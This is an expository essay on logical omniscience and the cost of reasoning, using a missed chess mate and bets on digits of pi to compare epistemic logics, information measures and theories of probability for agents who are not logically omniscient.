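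For some problems, the gap between finding an answer and checking it is even wider. The travelling salesman problem asks whether there is a round trip through a list of cities that is no longer than a given distance. Even for a few dozen cities there are astronomically many possible trips, but you can check a proposed trip by adding up its distances. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs like this, which a computer can check in polynomial time.

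Fraenkel (1996) explains in *Combinatorial Games* that the traveling salesman needs a single path through the tree of possibilities, but a chess player needs an entire subtree, with an answer to every move the opponent could make. He compares the salesman's problem to an autopsy and chess to surgery, because only the chess opponent resists.

The subtree for a winning strategy for White contains one move at each of White's turns and all 30 or so possible moves at each of Black's. Over 40 moves, this makes about 30⁴⁰ games, or 10⁵⁹. Someone given the complete list would not have to find White's moves but still could not check the strategy. Combining lines that reach the same position would shorten the list a great deal, but nobody knows how to make it short enough to check.

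A short proof would need a general idea like the rule of four in the counter game, which covers every line of play in one sentence and takes only a few more to prove. We can't rule out such an idea for chess on the ordinary board. But if every won position, on a board of any size, had a proof that a computer could check in polynomial time, then so would every "yes" answer to every problem in Exptime. Few complexity theorists expect this, though nobody has disproved it.

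### Putting the cost into the logic of knowledge

Hintikka's logic can't represent any of these differences. The agent knows the values of both tic-tac-toe and chess because both follow from rules she knows. Artemov and Kuznets (2014) use these games as a test case in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*. A good theory of knowledge should be able to explain why many adults can play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, why others can't, and why no one can do it in chess.

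They discuss two earlier systems by Ho Ngoc Duc, from a doctoral thesis of 2001. The first adds a symbol ⟨F⟩ for "after some effort" and weakens Hintikka's first principle:

K(A implies B) implies (KA implies ⟨F⟩KB)

In this system, an agent who knows A, and knows that A implies B, may come to know B if she makes the effort. This separates being able to take an easy step from having taken it. But the system has no measure of how much effort is needed, so working out tic-tac-toe and working out chess both count simply as "some effort". It also splits knowledge into two kinds, one too weak and the other too strong. Knowledge in the sense of K no longer requires the agent to do any reasoning, and what she can know after some effort again includes far more than anyone could feasibly work out.

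Duc's second system replaces the single operator K with a series, K⁰, K¹, K² and so on, where KⁿA means that *n* steps of reasoning are enough for the agent to know A. K⁰ covers what she already knows. Another operator, K∃, covers what she could know after some number of steps, which is the same as knowledge in Hintikka's system. Counting steps can distinguish tic-tac-toe from chess, because the simplest method finds the value of tic-tac-toe in a few thousand steps, while finding the value of chess takes vastly more, as far as anyone knows.

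However, the difference in the numbers comes from outside the logic. Duc relied on functions that give the number of steps each class of problems takes, and left them unspecified. Artemov and Kuznets add that *n* steps are enough only if the agent picks the right ones, since she may follow a bad line of reasoning for *n* steps without reaching the answer.

Artemov and Kuznets propose a test for whole theories of knowledge. In their view, an agent comes to know F by proving it, so if a theory implies that she knows F, the proof should be feasible. They measure feasibility against the length of the knowledge claim, because a claim that carries more information about how she knows F gives her more help in proving it. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem helped no one prove it, whereas the computer proof of the four colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map) contains all the information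 needed to verify the theorem.

The test comes in two strengths.

- A theory passes the weak test if some fixed polynomial limits the length of the shortest proof of F in terms of the length of the claim that the agent knows F.
- It passes the strong test if a computer can construct a proof of F from that claim in polynomial time.

Hintikka's logic almost certainly fails both tests. The claim KF is only one symbol longer than F, so if the logic passed the weak test, every truth of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") would have a proof of polynomial length. Most complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that some of these truths have only very long proofs, and the result depends on this conjecture. Restricting the agent's automatic knowledge to the axioms doesn't help, because she can still derive everything else, with longer proofs.

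Artemov and Kuznets describe a logic in which each knowledge claim includes the number of steps needed to reach it. An axiom takes one step. If "A implies B" takes *n* steps and A takes *m*, then B takes *n* + *m* + 1. They count *n* as *n* symbols in the length of the claim, as if it were written in tally marks. If proofs are measured by their number of lines, this logic passes the weak test. If the claim also records the structure of the proof and the axioms used, a computer can rebuild the proof, and the logic passes the strong test as well. This version is a form of justification logic, in which every knowledge claim comes with the reason for it.

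Taken literally, the test doesn't separate tic-tac-toe from chess either, because it applies to whole theories and depends on how proof lengths grow over infinitely many claims. For any single claim about the ordinary chessboard, some polynomial is always large enough, just as some program always prints the right answer. The games differ in how long the claims themselves are. In a logic that passes the test, the claim that an agent knows the value of tic-tac-toe is short enough for her to write down. The corresponding claim for chess is at least as long as the shortest proof, and no known method gives a proof that would fit in the universe.

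Artemov and Kuznets say that proving that a given chess strategy never loses is still infeasible with current technology, which is a fair description of the state of the art. The qualifier "by any known method" is needed because no one has proved how long the shortest such proof has to be. Before Nash's short proof, one might have guessed that proving the value of Hex required a long one.

### Whether calculation produces information

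Under the standard theory of information, which Shannon published two years before his chess paper, all of this work gives the player no information, even though it seems to give her something she didn't have before. In this theory an outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a certainty carries none. The value of chess follows from the rules, so it has probability 1 once the rules are given, and learning it provides zero bits. More generally, if *f* is a fixed calculation and X is uncertain, *f*(X) can have less entropy (average information) than X but never more.

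Around 1970, Hintikka tried to explain why deduction can be informative by distinguishing surface information from depth information. His method lists all the kinds of world that one can describe with a given number of nested uses of "there is" and "for every". Some of these descriptions are contradictory, but the contradiction may show up only when one expands them with more nesting. To measure surface information, one counts a description as possible until its contradiction shows up, whereas depth information is measured with all the contradictory descriptions excluded from the start, including those that nobody has detected. A deduction can therefore add surface information by exposing a contradiction, while depth information stays the same.

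At first sight, this suits chess quite well. "White can mate in two" nests three quantifiers (there is a move such that for every reply there is a move), and a statement about the whole game nests one for every turn. As a player analyses deeper, she rules out possibilities that had looked open.

But we can say the same things without quantifiers. Since a position has only finitely many moves, "there is a winning move" can be written as a list of statements joined by "or", and "every reply loses" as a list joined by "and". The whole calculation is then propositional logic, where surface information, by Hintikka's measure, doesn't increase however long the calculation takes. A player who solves the position does the same work under either wording, so the nesting of quantifiers can't be the right measure of what she gained.

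Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure information relative to the time an observer has. Suppose you want to send someone some data as briefly as possible. You first send a program that assigns a probability to each possible set of data, and then the data itself in a code based on those probabilities. The program must run within a time limit T. Of all such programs, take the one that makes the total message shortest on average:

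total length = length of the program + average of log₂(1/*P*(X))

Here *P*(X) is the probability the program assigns to the data. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first part the epiplexity, which is the structure that an observer with time T can learn. They call the second part the time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random to that observer. Both can change with the time limit, even though the data stays the same.

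A pseudorandom generator is a fixed program that stretches a short random seed of *k* bits into a much longer string of *n* bits, which no polynomial-time test can reliably tell from *n* coin tosses. By Shannon's measure the string contains only *k* bits of information, because the seed determines the whole string. Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers its time-bounded entropy is close to *n*, while its epiplexity is close to a small constant. To these observers, a deterministic calculation has created a great deal of apparent randomness and almost nothing to learn. The proof assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which nearly all cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

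Other calculations also produce structure. In one experiment, the team trained language models to predict rows of 64 cells, each on or off, after 48 rounds of a simple rule that updates every cell from its own state and its neighbours'. Under one rule, the models soon predicted the results almost perfectly. Under another, they made no progress, so the output was effectively random for these models. Under a third, they kept improving slowly with more computing time, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three programs that generated the data were all short and about the same length.

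Finzi and colleagues apply the same idea to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing only against itself. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by backward induction if it had enough time. Yet AlphaZero's networks contain tens of millions of adjustable numbers, which encode a good deal about openings, tactics and the value of the pieces. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the computation produced this information. An observer with unlimited time would not need it, because she could use the short program instead.

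The conclusion is plausible, but the number of parameters is weak evidence for it. Finzi and colleagues warn that the space needed to store a network's parameters directly can greatly overstate how much information the network holds, and they report no measurement of AlphaZero's epiplexity. They did measure epiplexity for a large collection of online chess games. Some models saw the moves first and then the final position, which can be worked out by replaying the moves. Others saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. In Shannon's theory, the order does not change the total information. But with enough computing time, putting the final position first gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, and models trained that way were later better at judging which side had the advantage in a position.

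The new measure works for families of data, such as the games in a large collection, but it doesn't help with a single fixed fact, such as the value of chess. By its definition, the best program for describing that value is one of three tiny programs that each print a possible answer. The best program gives the correct value probability 1 within any reasonable time limit, so the time-bounded entropy is zero and the epiplexity is only the length of that program. The definition picks out this program even though a player who knows the rules of chess can't tell which of the three it is.

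## How a mind can hold the premises and miss the conclusion

Nobody knows how a perfectly played game of chess would end because the calculation is too long to carry out, but players also miss consequences that they could work out in less than a minute. In the 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz gives an example from his own play. He makes a move without seeing that it allows his opponent to checkmate him in two moves. A friend could explain afterwards that the opponent can move a bishop to a certain square, that Schwarz then has to do one of two things, and that both allow checkmate. Schwarz already knew every fact in this explanation when he made his move.

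### The missed mate

A check is an attack on the king that the player must answer at once. If there is no answer, it is checkmate and the game is over. Schwarz doesn't describe the position, but Black's king could be on the back row behind three of his own pawns. White threatens to move a rook to that row and give checkmate, since the pawns block the king's escape. Black sees the threat and pushes a pawn forward so the king can escape through the gap.

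White replies by giving check with a bishop on the diagonal that runs through the gap to the king. The bishop also attacks the gap, so the king has to step sideways along the back row, either into the corner, where the rook gives checkmate after all, or towards the centre, where White's second bishop does.

(In chess notation, White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and bishops on c1 and f1. Black has a king on g8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and his other pieces are too far away to help. Play goes 1...f5 2.Bc4+, and then either 2...Kh8 3.Re8 mate or 2...Kf8 3.Ba3 mate.)

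To foresee this, Black has to put together about eight facts.

1. White's first bishop can reach the diagonal and give check.
2. From there it also attacks the gap.
3. The king can then move only into the corner or towards the centre.
4. In the corner, Black's own pawns hem the king in.
5. The rook can reach the back row.
6. If the king moves towards the centre, the second bishop can give check.
7. The rook then attacks two of the squares next to the king.
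8. The first bishop attacks two more, and a pawn occupies the last one.

Black would have agreed to any of these if asked. He even had the fifth in mind, because it was the reason he pushed the pawn. But he hadn't concluded that pushing the pawn allows a mate in two.

### Ignorance about words

Robert Stalnaker wanted to explain such failures without giving up possible worlds. In his view, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. He therefore identified what a person believes with the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. But necessary truths are true in every possible world, so they all count as a single belief that everyone has.

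Stalnaker concluded that people who seem ignorant of a necessary truth are really ignorant about words. Soysal's *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience* gives the example of someone who doesn't seem to know that 5,801 is prime. On this view, she doesn't know that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses a necessary truth. Some cases do work like this. Schwarz imagines walking in a T-shirt, confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, and saying that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. The two temperatures are the same, so he is unsure only about the Fahrenheit scale.

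But Black understands the words "mate in two", and his mistake was a move rather than a statement. In *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Tang (2023) report a similar objection from Jago, that failing to spot a winning strategy in chess hardly seems to be a lack of linguistic knowledge. A defender could answer that the representation needn't be a sentence, and that Black may have failed to recognise the position in front of him as one that allows a mate in two.

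The answer doesn't help much, because of a difficulty that Stalnaker himself pointed out. Someone may know that the axioms of a logical system are true and that its rules lead only from truths to truths. It follows that every theorem is true, so if he knows everything that follows from what he knows, he knows of each theorem that it is true. Similarly, Black knows which arrangements count as checkmate under the rules and how each piece can move, and it follows that this arrangement allows a mate in two. We still need to explain how he can miss this. Stalnaker looked for an explanation in fragmented beliefs, and Soysal looks for one in computation.

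### Worlds that only look possible

Hintikka changed his mind about logical omniscience in a 1975 paper. As Jago recounts, he gave up the assumption that every world a person can't rule out is logically possible. People also have to consider options "which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions". On this view, Black didn't know his move was a blunder because he couldn't rule out an impossible world in which it was safe. The account has the advantage of taking his mistake at face value, because his belief that the move was safe is true in that world.

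Schwarz asks what this world would be like. Black knew that White's bishop could move to the diagonal and that the check couldn't be ignored, which rules out a world where either is false. Schwarz finds no other answer plausible. He also thinks any answer would miss the point, because Black had the information but failed to access it.

Hintikka's own theory suggests an answer by treating "there is" and "for every" as instructions to draw an object from an urn. The urn's contents stay the same between draws in an ordinary world, but in one of his impossible worlds they may change after a certain number of draws, and nobody who considers fewer draws can tell the difference. "White can mate in two" requires three draws, one for each move. Black's impossible world could therefore be normal for the first two draws but have no checkmating moves in the urn for the third.

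This answer is definite but hard to believe, because one of the missing moves would be the rook's move to the back row, which is the move Black feared.

A better reply to Schwarz is that the impossible world needn't break any particular rule. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) defines an impossible world by the set of statements that are true in it, which can be any set. Black's world could contain all eight facts and the statement that his move is safe. Only someone who put the facts together would notice the contradiction.

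But if anything can be true in such worlds, we again have agents who can't reason at all. *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto, 2019) mentions proposals that distinguish blatant impossibilities, such as 2 + 2 = 5, from subtle ones, such as the falsity of Fermat's Last Theorem. A moderately competent agent can rule out the blatant ones but often not the subtle ones. This fits Black well, but a contradiction is subtle for him if he would find it hard to detect, so calling it subtle doesn't explain why he finds it harder to detect than another.

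### Statements that never came to mind

Black may never have wondered whether his move allows a mate in two. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern built a theory of knowledge around this idea in 1988. In their theory, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world she considers possible and is on a list of statements she is aware of. "This move allows a mate in two" is true in every world Black considers possible, but it isn't on his list, so he doesn't know it.

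This naturally describes a player who moves without considering the opponent's reply. But a more careful player might ask whether the move allows a mate in two, think for a while and wrongly decide that it doesn't. He is aware of the statement that it does, and that statement is true in all his worlds, so by the definition he knows it. If he counts as aware of it only once he has worked out that it is true, then "unaware" means only that he hasn't worked it out.

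The theory also can't represent Black's false belief that his move is safe. All the worlds in an awareness model are logically possible, and Black's worlds agree with the rules and the position on the board, so his move isn't safe in any of them. The model can only represent him as failing to see that the move is a blunder. Halpern and Pucella prove more generally that if an agent considers at least one world possible, all the statements she knows in an awareness model must be consistent with one another.

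Hawke and colleagues object to dividing knowledge into explicit knowledge, which requires awareness, and implicit knowledge, which doesn't. Since an agent can be aware of any set of statements, it could explicitly know that Jones is horrendously late without explicitly knowing that he is late. They think this is impossible even for someone who draws no inferences, because the second statement is part of the first one's meaning.

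They also deny that an agent can always make implicit knowledge explicit by thinking. Suppose Beth knows one theorem because her tutor told her, and believes another because her professor told her, but the professor is wrong. If she then proves the two inconsistent, she may reasonably doubt her tutor, and so no longer know the true theorem. Black's case is simpler, because working out the mate would give him no reason to doubt anything he can see on the board.

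### What the player's procedure returns

Black presumably checked his move before making it. Suppose he looked through White's possible replies for an immediate checkmate. He would correctly have found none, but this procedure can't detect a mate in two. In the theory of algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed in 1994, each agent has an algorithm that takes a statement and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent knows exactly the statements for which it returns "Yes". Black's algorithm returns "?" for the statement that White can mate in two, so he doesn't know it. If we drop the requirement that the answers be correct, the theory can also describe false beliefs, since Black's algorithm may then return "Yes" for "this move is safe".

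Soysal supports the computational approach with a similar case. Ola and Pars know the same rules and see the same position, but only Ola knows that Black can mate in three, because only she has an efficient way of computing it. It is hard to see what else could explain the difference in what they know.

Soysal, however, finds the 1994 theory too simple as an account of knowledge. Its agents show their knowledge only by answering questions, whereas a chess player mostly shows it by making moves. The theory also leaves out desires, although people give the right answer only if they want to. The first version of her own account gives two conditions for knowing that a mathematical sentence is true.

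- The agent's information implies that the sentence is true.
- If someone asks her whether it is true, the agent has an algorithm that reliably returns "True" without using more than a given amount of time, attention or other resources.

If we extend this to chess, Black might know about the mate by a standard that allows him five minutes but not by one that allows him five seconds. Soysal can also distinguish different ways of knowing the same thing. Ola can work out that 197 × 49 = 9,653 in her head, while Pars has only memorised the answer. Like Pars, a player who has only memorised one mating trap would not know what to play if a pawn stood on a different square.

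Soysal doesn't require the algorithm to have run, because she regards knowledge as an ability. But many players who miss a mate in two would find it within seconds if someone told them to look for one. Such a player would pass a test based on questions, and so would count as knowing about the mate even as he made the move that allowed it. For chess, the test must therefore concern what he can compute unprompted while choosing a move.

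### Three models of the same player

Halpern and Pucella review a theorem showing that impossible worlds, awareness and algorithms are interchangeable in one respect. For any finite list of statements and any consistent description of the facts, each approach has a model in which the description is true and Black knows exactly the statements on the list.

The proof is simple. In the awareness model, Black considers no worlds possible, which makes every statement trivially true in all of them, and he is aware of exactly the statements on the list. In the impossible-worlds model, he considers only one world possible, and exactly those statements are true in it. In the algorithmic model, his algorithm returns "Yes" for those statements and no others.

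We therefore couldn't tell which approach was right even from a complete record of what Black knew and didn't know. The three approaches begin to differ once we require Black to consider at least one world that is really possible, as his false belief showed. Halpern and Pucella find that the differences matter most when the models include probabilities. On their own, though, all three only redescribe the missed mate. To explain it, we also need to know why a statement was missing from the list, or how the algorithm works.

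### Beliefs in fragments

The American philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained in 1982 that his beliefs had been divided into fragments that guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street's direction, and another contained the belief about the railway's. Both contained the belief that the street and railway were roughly parallel, but no fragment contained all three beliefs.

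Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this idea into a theory of decision. In their opening example, Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless John Watson solves a difficult logic problem by noon. With seconds left, the answer is on a note that Moriarty has accidentally left within easy reach. Watson should obviously be allowed to look. But in standard decision theory he is already certain of every logical truth, so he would learn nothing from the note, and looking isn't worth even the small effort.

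Elga and Rayo propose that the information a person can use depends on the situation. Two people are trying to find a six-letter word that ends in "mt". Both can spell "dreamt" and would say yes if asked whether it ends in "mt", but only one of them thinks of it. The other can use this information to answer the question but not to solve the puzzle. Elga and Rayo represent this with an access table, which gives a person's probabilities for each kind of situation. A simplified table for Black might look like this.

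| What Black is thinking about | What he can use in choosing a move |
|---|---|
| The rook | It can reach the back row, but the king can then escape through the gap |
| The first bishop | It can give check and attack the gap |
| The second bishop | It can give check if the king moves towards the centre |

Black pushed the pawn while he was thinking about the rook.

This explains how Black's friend can help him without telling him anything new. In Elga and Rayo's model, whenever a person considers new statements, the obvious logical connections between them become available and stay available. Suppose Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a certain complicated sentence is true. Watson goes through it piece by piece. One part is true exactly when it is sunny, another exactly when it is windy, and a third exactly when it isn't both. The parts can't all be true, so the sentence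 is a contradiction, and Watson declines the bet. The friend leads Black through the position in the same way.

The theory also treats thinking as something a person can choose to do. Before he moves, Black can ask whether another minute thinking about the bishops is likely to be worth it. Elga and Rayo admit that this could lead to a regress, because deciding whether to think also takes thought. They accept that at some point a person just has to choose.

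Soysal objects that a chess player is engaged in a single task and has the rules and the position in mind throughout, so there is no independent reason to think that his knowledge of the rules is split into separate fragments.

Bjerring and Tang argue that fragments wouldn't solve the problem. Each fragment is a set of possible worlds, so it still includes every consequence of its contents. If a single fragment contains two premises and a few rules of inference, it also contains conclusions that no human could work out. A defender may reply that a person can know a rule in general without seeing that it applies in a particular case. Bjerring and Tang ask how this could happen to someone who understands both the rule and the premises. A defender could instead make the fragments so small that premises and rules never occur together, but then a person might fail to draw even the easiest conclusions.

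Schwarz objects that players can usually combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight. He knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. We could try giving Black a separate fragment for every set of three facts. With eight facts, this makes 56 fragments, none of which contains enough to reveal the mate. The model would fit Black's behaviour, but only because we had listed every combination he can manage. Elga and Rayo mention the worry that an access table with too many rows becomes a mere list of dispositions and explains nothing.

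Unlike the three interchangeable models, fragmentation makes a prediction, since each fragment should guide behaviour in some situation. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* uses this prediction against Lewis's own example. The fragment that contained the street's direction also had to contain the consequence that the railway didn't run north to south, so Lewis should have acted on that consequence in some situations. But if he had never drawn the conclusion, he may never have acted on it.

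### A limited number of steps

Combining eight facts two at a time takes seven steps, while combining three takes two. If Black had time for only two or three steps before his move, he could combine three facts but not eight, as Schwarz observes.

It is difficult to allow for these steps without allowing for every step. If Black had to believe everything within three steps of anything he believes, he would be omniscient again, for the reason Dogramaci gave about easy inferences. Counting only three steps from a fixed set of starting beliefs would make the third step easy and the fourth impossible, although the fourth may be just as simple.

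Solaki (2021), in *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, avoids this by treating each inference as an action that uses up cognitive resources. An agent can apply a rule only if she has enough left. She is logically competent, since she can take any step her resources allow, but she won't reach every conclusion. Solaki argues that limited reasoners should be able to meet standards of rationality. By such a standard, we can blame Black for missing the mate only if he had the resources to look for it.

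The account depends on how we count steps. An experienced player may recognise the whole pattern in what amounts to a single step, while a beginner has to check every square. If we work out Black's budget from the fact that he missed the mate, we can't then use the budget to explain why he missed it. We would have to measure the budget in other positions first. Even then, we wouldn't know which steps he would take, and he may have used them all on the rook.

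### Information that is hard to retrieve

Schwarz's own explanation is that the player has all the information but hasn't converted it into the form he needs in order to act. He compares the mate to a lesson he gave his ten-year-old daughter. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. For a number with the digits *a* and *b*, the reason is that

10*a* + *b* = 9*a* + (*a* + *b*)

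and 9*a* is always divisible by 3. She already knew every fact he used, and the explanation only helped her to put them together.

Schwarz pictures memory as a large database that holds information in many formats. A person can fail to retrieve information in the format they need because converting it is too hard or because the relevant part of the database is poorly indexed. For instance, Black may have stored the bishop's possible moves as lines on the board when he needed a list of squares his king couldn't enter.

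*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* makes this idea more precise, starting from a simple machine that Stalnaker described. The machine receives two whole numbers. One part reports whether the first is odd or even, and another part does the same for the second. If the numbers are 1571 and 1591, both parts report "odd", so the sum must be even. But nothing the machine does depends on whether the sum is even until someone adds a third part that combines the two reports. A system has access to information for a given purpose if it is disposed to make the relevant behaviour depend on that information. Black lacked this access, because he would have pushed the pawn whether or not the move allowed a mate in two.

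A second imaginary machine tries to turn one logical formula into another within a limited time. It may get from formula A to formula B, and from B to C, but run out of time going from A to C. The time limit explains why the machine can manage easy steps but not long chains, so we don't have to suppose that its beliefs are divided into fragments.

The definition of access only identifies what Black's move failed to depend on. Explaining the blunder also requires a description of how he processes information, which this approach doesn't yet provide for human beings. Schwarz isn't sure that a general model is possible, because what people fail to retrieve may follow no simple pattern at the level of beliefs.

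The word "retrieve" also suggests that the conclusion was already in the player's mind. This is plausible for a mate that a friend can explain in four sentences, but much less so for the value of chess, which nobody could explain.

### What would help the player

The accounts differ in what kind of help should be enough for Black to find the mate.

| Account | Help that should be enough |
|---|---|
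| Ignorance about words | Learning what "mate in two" means |
| Awareness | Hearing the question "Can White mate in two?" |
| Algorithms | More time, or a better way of searching |
| Fragments | Having all eight facts in mind at once |
| Limited steps | More time, or an intermediate conclusion to start from |
| Retrieval | A reminder, or the same information in a more convenient form |

Impossible worlds are missing from the table because the account makes no prediction until someone adds a rule about which worlds Black can exclude.

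Experience with chess problems counts against some of these explanations. Someone solving a mate-in-two problem understands the words and has the question in front of her, but may still need an evening to find the answer. So a lack of awareness can't be the whole explanation, although it may be the right one for players who never thought to look. Fragmentation has a similar problem. A person who read the eight facts in a random order would have them all in mind, but would probably still need a moment to see that together they imply a mate.

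More time clearly helps, as the accounts based on algorithms and on limited steps both predict. But most players find a mate more easily from a diagram than from a list of pieces and squares, even though the list contains the same information and the proof has the same number of steps. Solaki's approach could allow for this by treating the steps as more demanding when the player starts from a list. But to explain why they are more demanding, we would need an account of how people retrieve and convert information.

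## Probabilities for questions that logic has already settled

A player who can't work out whether a move is safe still has to move, so she has to judge how likely it is to be safe. The American statistician Leonard Savage described a simpler problem of this kind in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), in which someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digits follow from the definition of π, so the standard theory of probability requires the bettor to compute the digit first, even if this costs more than the prize.

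Suppose a correct guess wins £1 and computing the digit takes £5 of computer time. A guess has one chance in ten of being right, so it is worth 10p. Knowing the digit would be worth only 90p more, so a sensible person would guess. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether trying to do so would lead to paradox. He suspected it would but couldn't prove it.

### How one chance in ten breaks the axioms

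The guesser gives a probability of 0.1 to each of ten statements, from "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9". This violates the probability axioms, even though the statements exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1. If the digit is 7, that follows from the definition of π, so the axioms require a probability of 1 for "the digit is 7" and 0 for the other nine. For the same reason, they forbid being 70% confident that chess is a draw.

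The usual defence of the axioms is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together lose her money whatever happens. If she gives "the digit is 7" a probability of 0.1, she considers 10p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the digit is 7. Someone who has computed the digit can buy this ticket from her for 10p and collect £1. The digit is 7 in every logically possible world, so she loses 90p in all of them, and by the standard argument she is irrational.

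But only someone who has computed the digit can see that she is bound to lose. The statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Ian Hacking both used this point to repair the theory, Good by changing an axiom and Hacking by changing the argument for it.

### Good's dynamic probability

In the standard theory, if E implies H, then H has probability 1 given E. Good required this only once the person has seen that E implies H. He also attached a time to each probability. Writing P*ₜ* for a person's probabilities at time *t*, his version is:

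P*ₜ*(H given E) = 1, if by time *t* the person has seen that E implies H

Because calculation alone can change the result, Good first called it "evolving probability" and later, in a 1977 paper on computer chess and the measurement of knowledge, "dynamic probability". The guesser may give "the digit is 7" a probability of 0.1 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, after running a program, even though the program's output is all she has newly observed. The two values are consistent because they belong to different times.

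At any one time, her probabilities must still be consistent with what she has already seen. She knows that exactly one of the ten digits is correct, so her ten probabilities must add up to 1. If she gave each digit 0.2, anyone could sell her all ten tickets at 20p each and pay back only £1 of the £2.

Good also measured how much information a person gains from a calculation. If she gave a statement probability *p* and then proves it, she gains log₂(1/*p*) bits of what he called dynamic information. Confirming that the digit is 7 therefore yields log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while learning only that it isn't 7 yields log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. If she first finds that the digit is odd, she gains 1 bit, and finding which of the five odd digits it is then yields another 2.3, for the same total of 3.3.

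In Shannon's theory all of these calculations yield zero bits. Good's measure also works for a single fixed fact, such as the value of chess, unlike the time-bounded measure of Finzi and colleagues. But Good's measure depends entirely on the person's own probabilities, so someone who had put 0.5 on 7 because it was her lucky number would gain only one bit. It also doesn't depend on how much work the calculation took. If someone proved that chess is a draw, a player who had been 70% confident of a draw would gain about half a bit from an enormous amount of computing.

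### Today's estimate and tomorrow's

Good's axiom allows probabilities to change, even in ways a person could have predicted. A further condition rules out predictable changes by saying that her estimate today should equal the expected value of her estimate tomorrow, which is the average of the estimates she might have then, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A quantity that behaves like this is called a martingale.

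Suppose the guesser plans to find out tonight only whether the digit is odd. She gives odd a probability of 0.5. If the digit is odd, five candidates will remain, and she will give 7 a probability of 0.2. If it is even, she will give 7 a probability of 0. The expected value of her probability for 7 tonight is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1, which is the probability she gives 7 now.

For the general case, let *r*₁ to *r*ₖ be all the results that a calculation might have. If exactly one of them must occur, the rules of probability give

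P(H) = P(*r*₁)P(H given *r*₁) + ... + P(*r*ₖ)P(H given *r*ₖ)

If she plans to adopt P(H given *r*) as her new estimate when the result is *r*, the right-hand side is the expected value of tomorrow's estimate. There is also a betting argument. If her estimate were 0.1 today but she expected it to average 0.15 tomorrow, she would willingly sell a ticket for 10p today and expect to buy it back for 15p tomorrow, losing 5p on average by her own reckoning.

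It follows that even a calculation that finds nothing should usually change the estimate. Suppose a mathematician is 80% confident of a conjecture about whole numbers and runs an overnight computer search that she thinks has a 4% chance of finding a counterexample. A counterexample would reduce her confidence to zero. If the search finds none, her confidence should rise to 0.8/0.96, or about 83%, which keeps the average over both outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, at 80%. Similarly, if a chess player notices that her first impressions of a certain kind of attack are usually too hopeful, she should lower her estimate of such an attack before she starts to calculate.

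The condition doesn't determine what her estimate should be. Someone who gives "the digit is 7" a probability of 0.9 for no reason can satisfy it. It also applies only if she can list the possible results of a calculation in advance and give them probabilities, but people often learn something from a calculation that they had never thought of.

### Bets that someone has to settle

Hacking (2012) repaired the theory in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, which first appeared in 1967 as a reply to Savage. A bet on a digit of π pays only when somebody finds out the digit. Until then, the outcomes that matter to the bettors are the ten they can't yet rule out, even though logic excludes nine of them. A fair Dutch book must therefore make the bettor lose money in all ten. The guesser who sells a ticket on 7 for 10p loses 90p if the digit is 7 but gains 10p if it is anything else, so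 the bet is not a fair Dutch book against her.

Hacking compares two people who are guessing, one about products of binary numbers and the other about stops on the Underground. Both could find the answer, the first by multiplying and the second by looking at a map, and both may have more important things to do. But under the standard theory, the first is wrong to be uncertain at all, while the second may be uncertain until she looks.

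*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) turns Hacking's idea into a general theory. According to the Dutch book argument, a person is irrational if she accepts bets when refusing them would have been better in every world. By a similar argument, her beliefs are irrational if other beliefs would have been more accurate in every world. Both conclusions depend on which worlds we count. If we counted only the actual world, every losing bet would be irrational, which confuses being rational with being right. Counting only the worlds that are possible in the strictest sense is also too restrictive. The American activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture, so there is no possible world in which Carmichael did something and Ture didn't. But someone who doesn't know about the name change isn't irrational to bet that one of them did something the other didn't.

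Pettigrew argues that the same applies to logic. We should count the worlds that the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity, which are her personal possibilities. Her probabilities are acceptable if they are weighted averages of the truth values in these worlds, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

He illustrates this with three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B" but the person hasn't yet looked at C's structure.

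| What she has noticed | Worlds left | What her probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | Anything from 0 to 1 for each sentence |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | C is at least as probable as A and as B, and no more probable than their sum |
| A and B can't both be true | 3 | C is exactly as probable as the sum of A and B |

If she gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.4, she may at first give C any value, even 0.1. Once she sees that C means "A or B", she must choose a value from 0.4 to 0.7, and once she also sees that A and B exclude each other, the value must be 0.7. Each of the familiar probability axioms constrains her only once she notices the logical relations it depends on.

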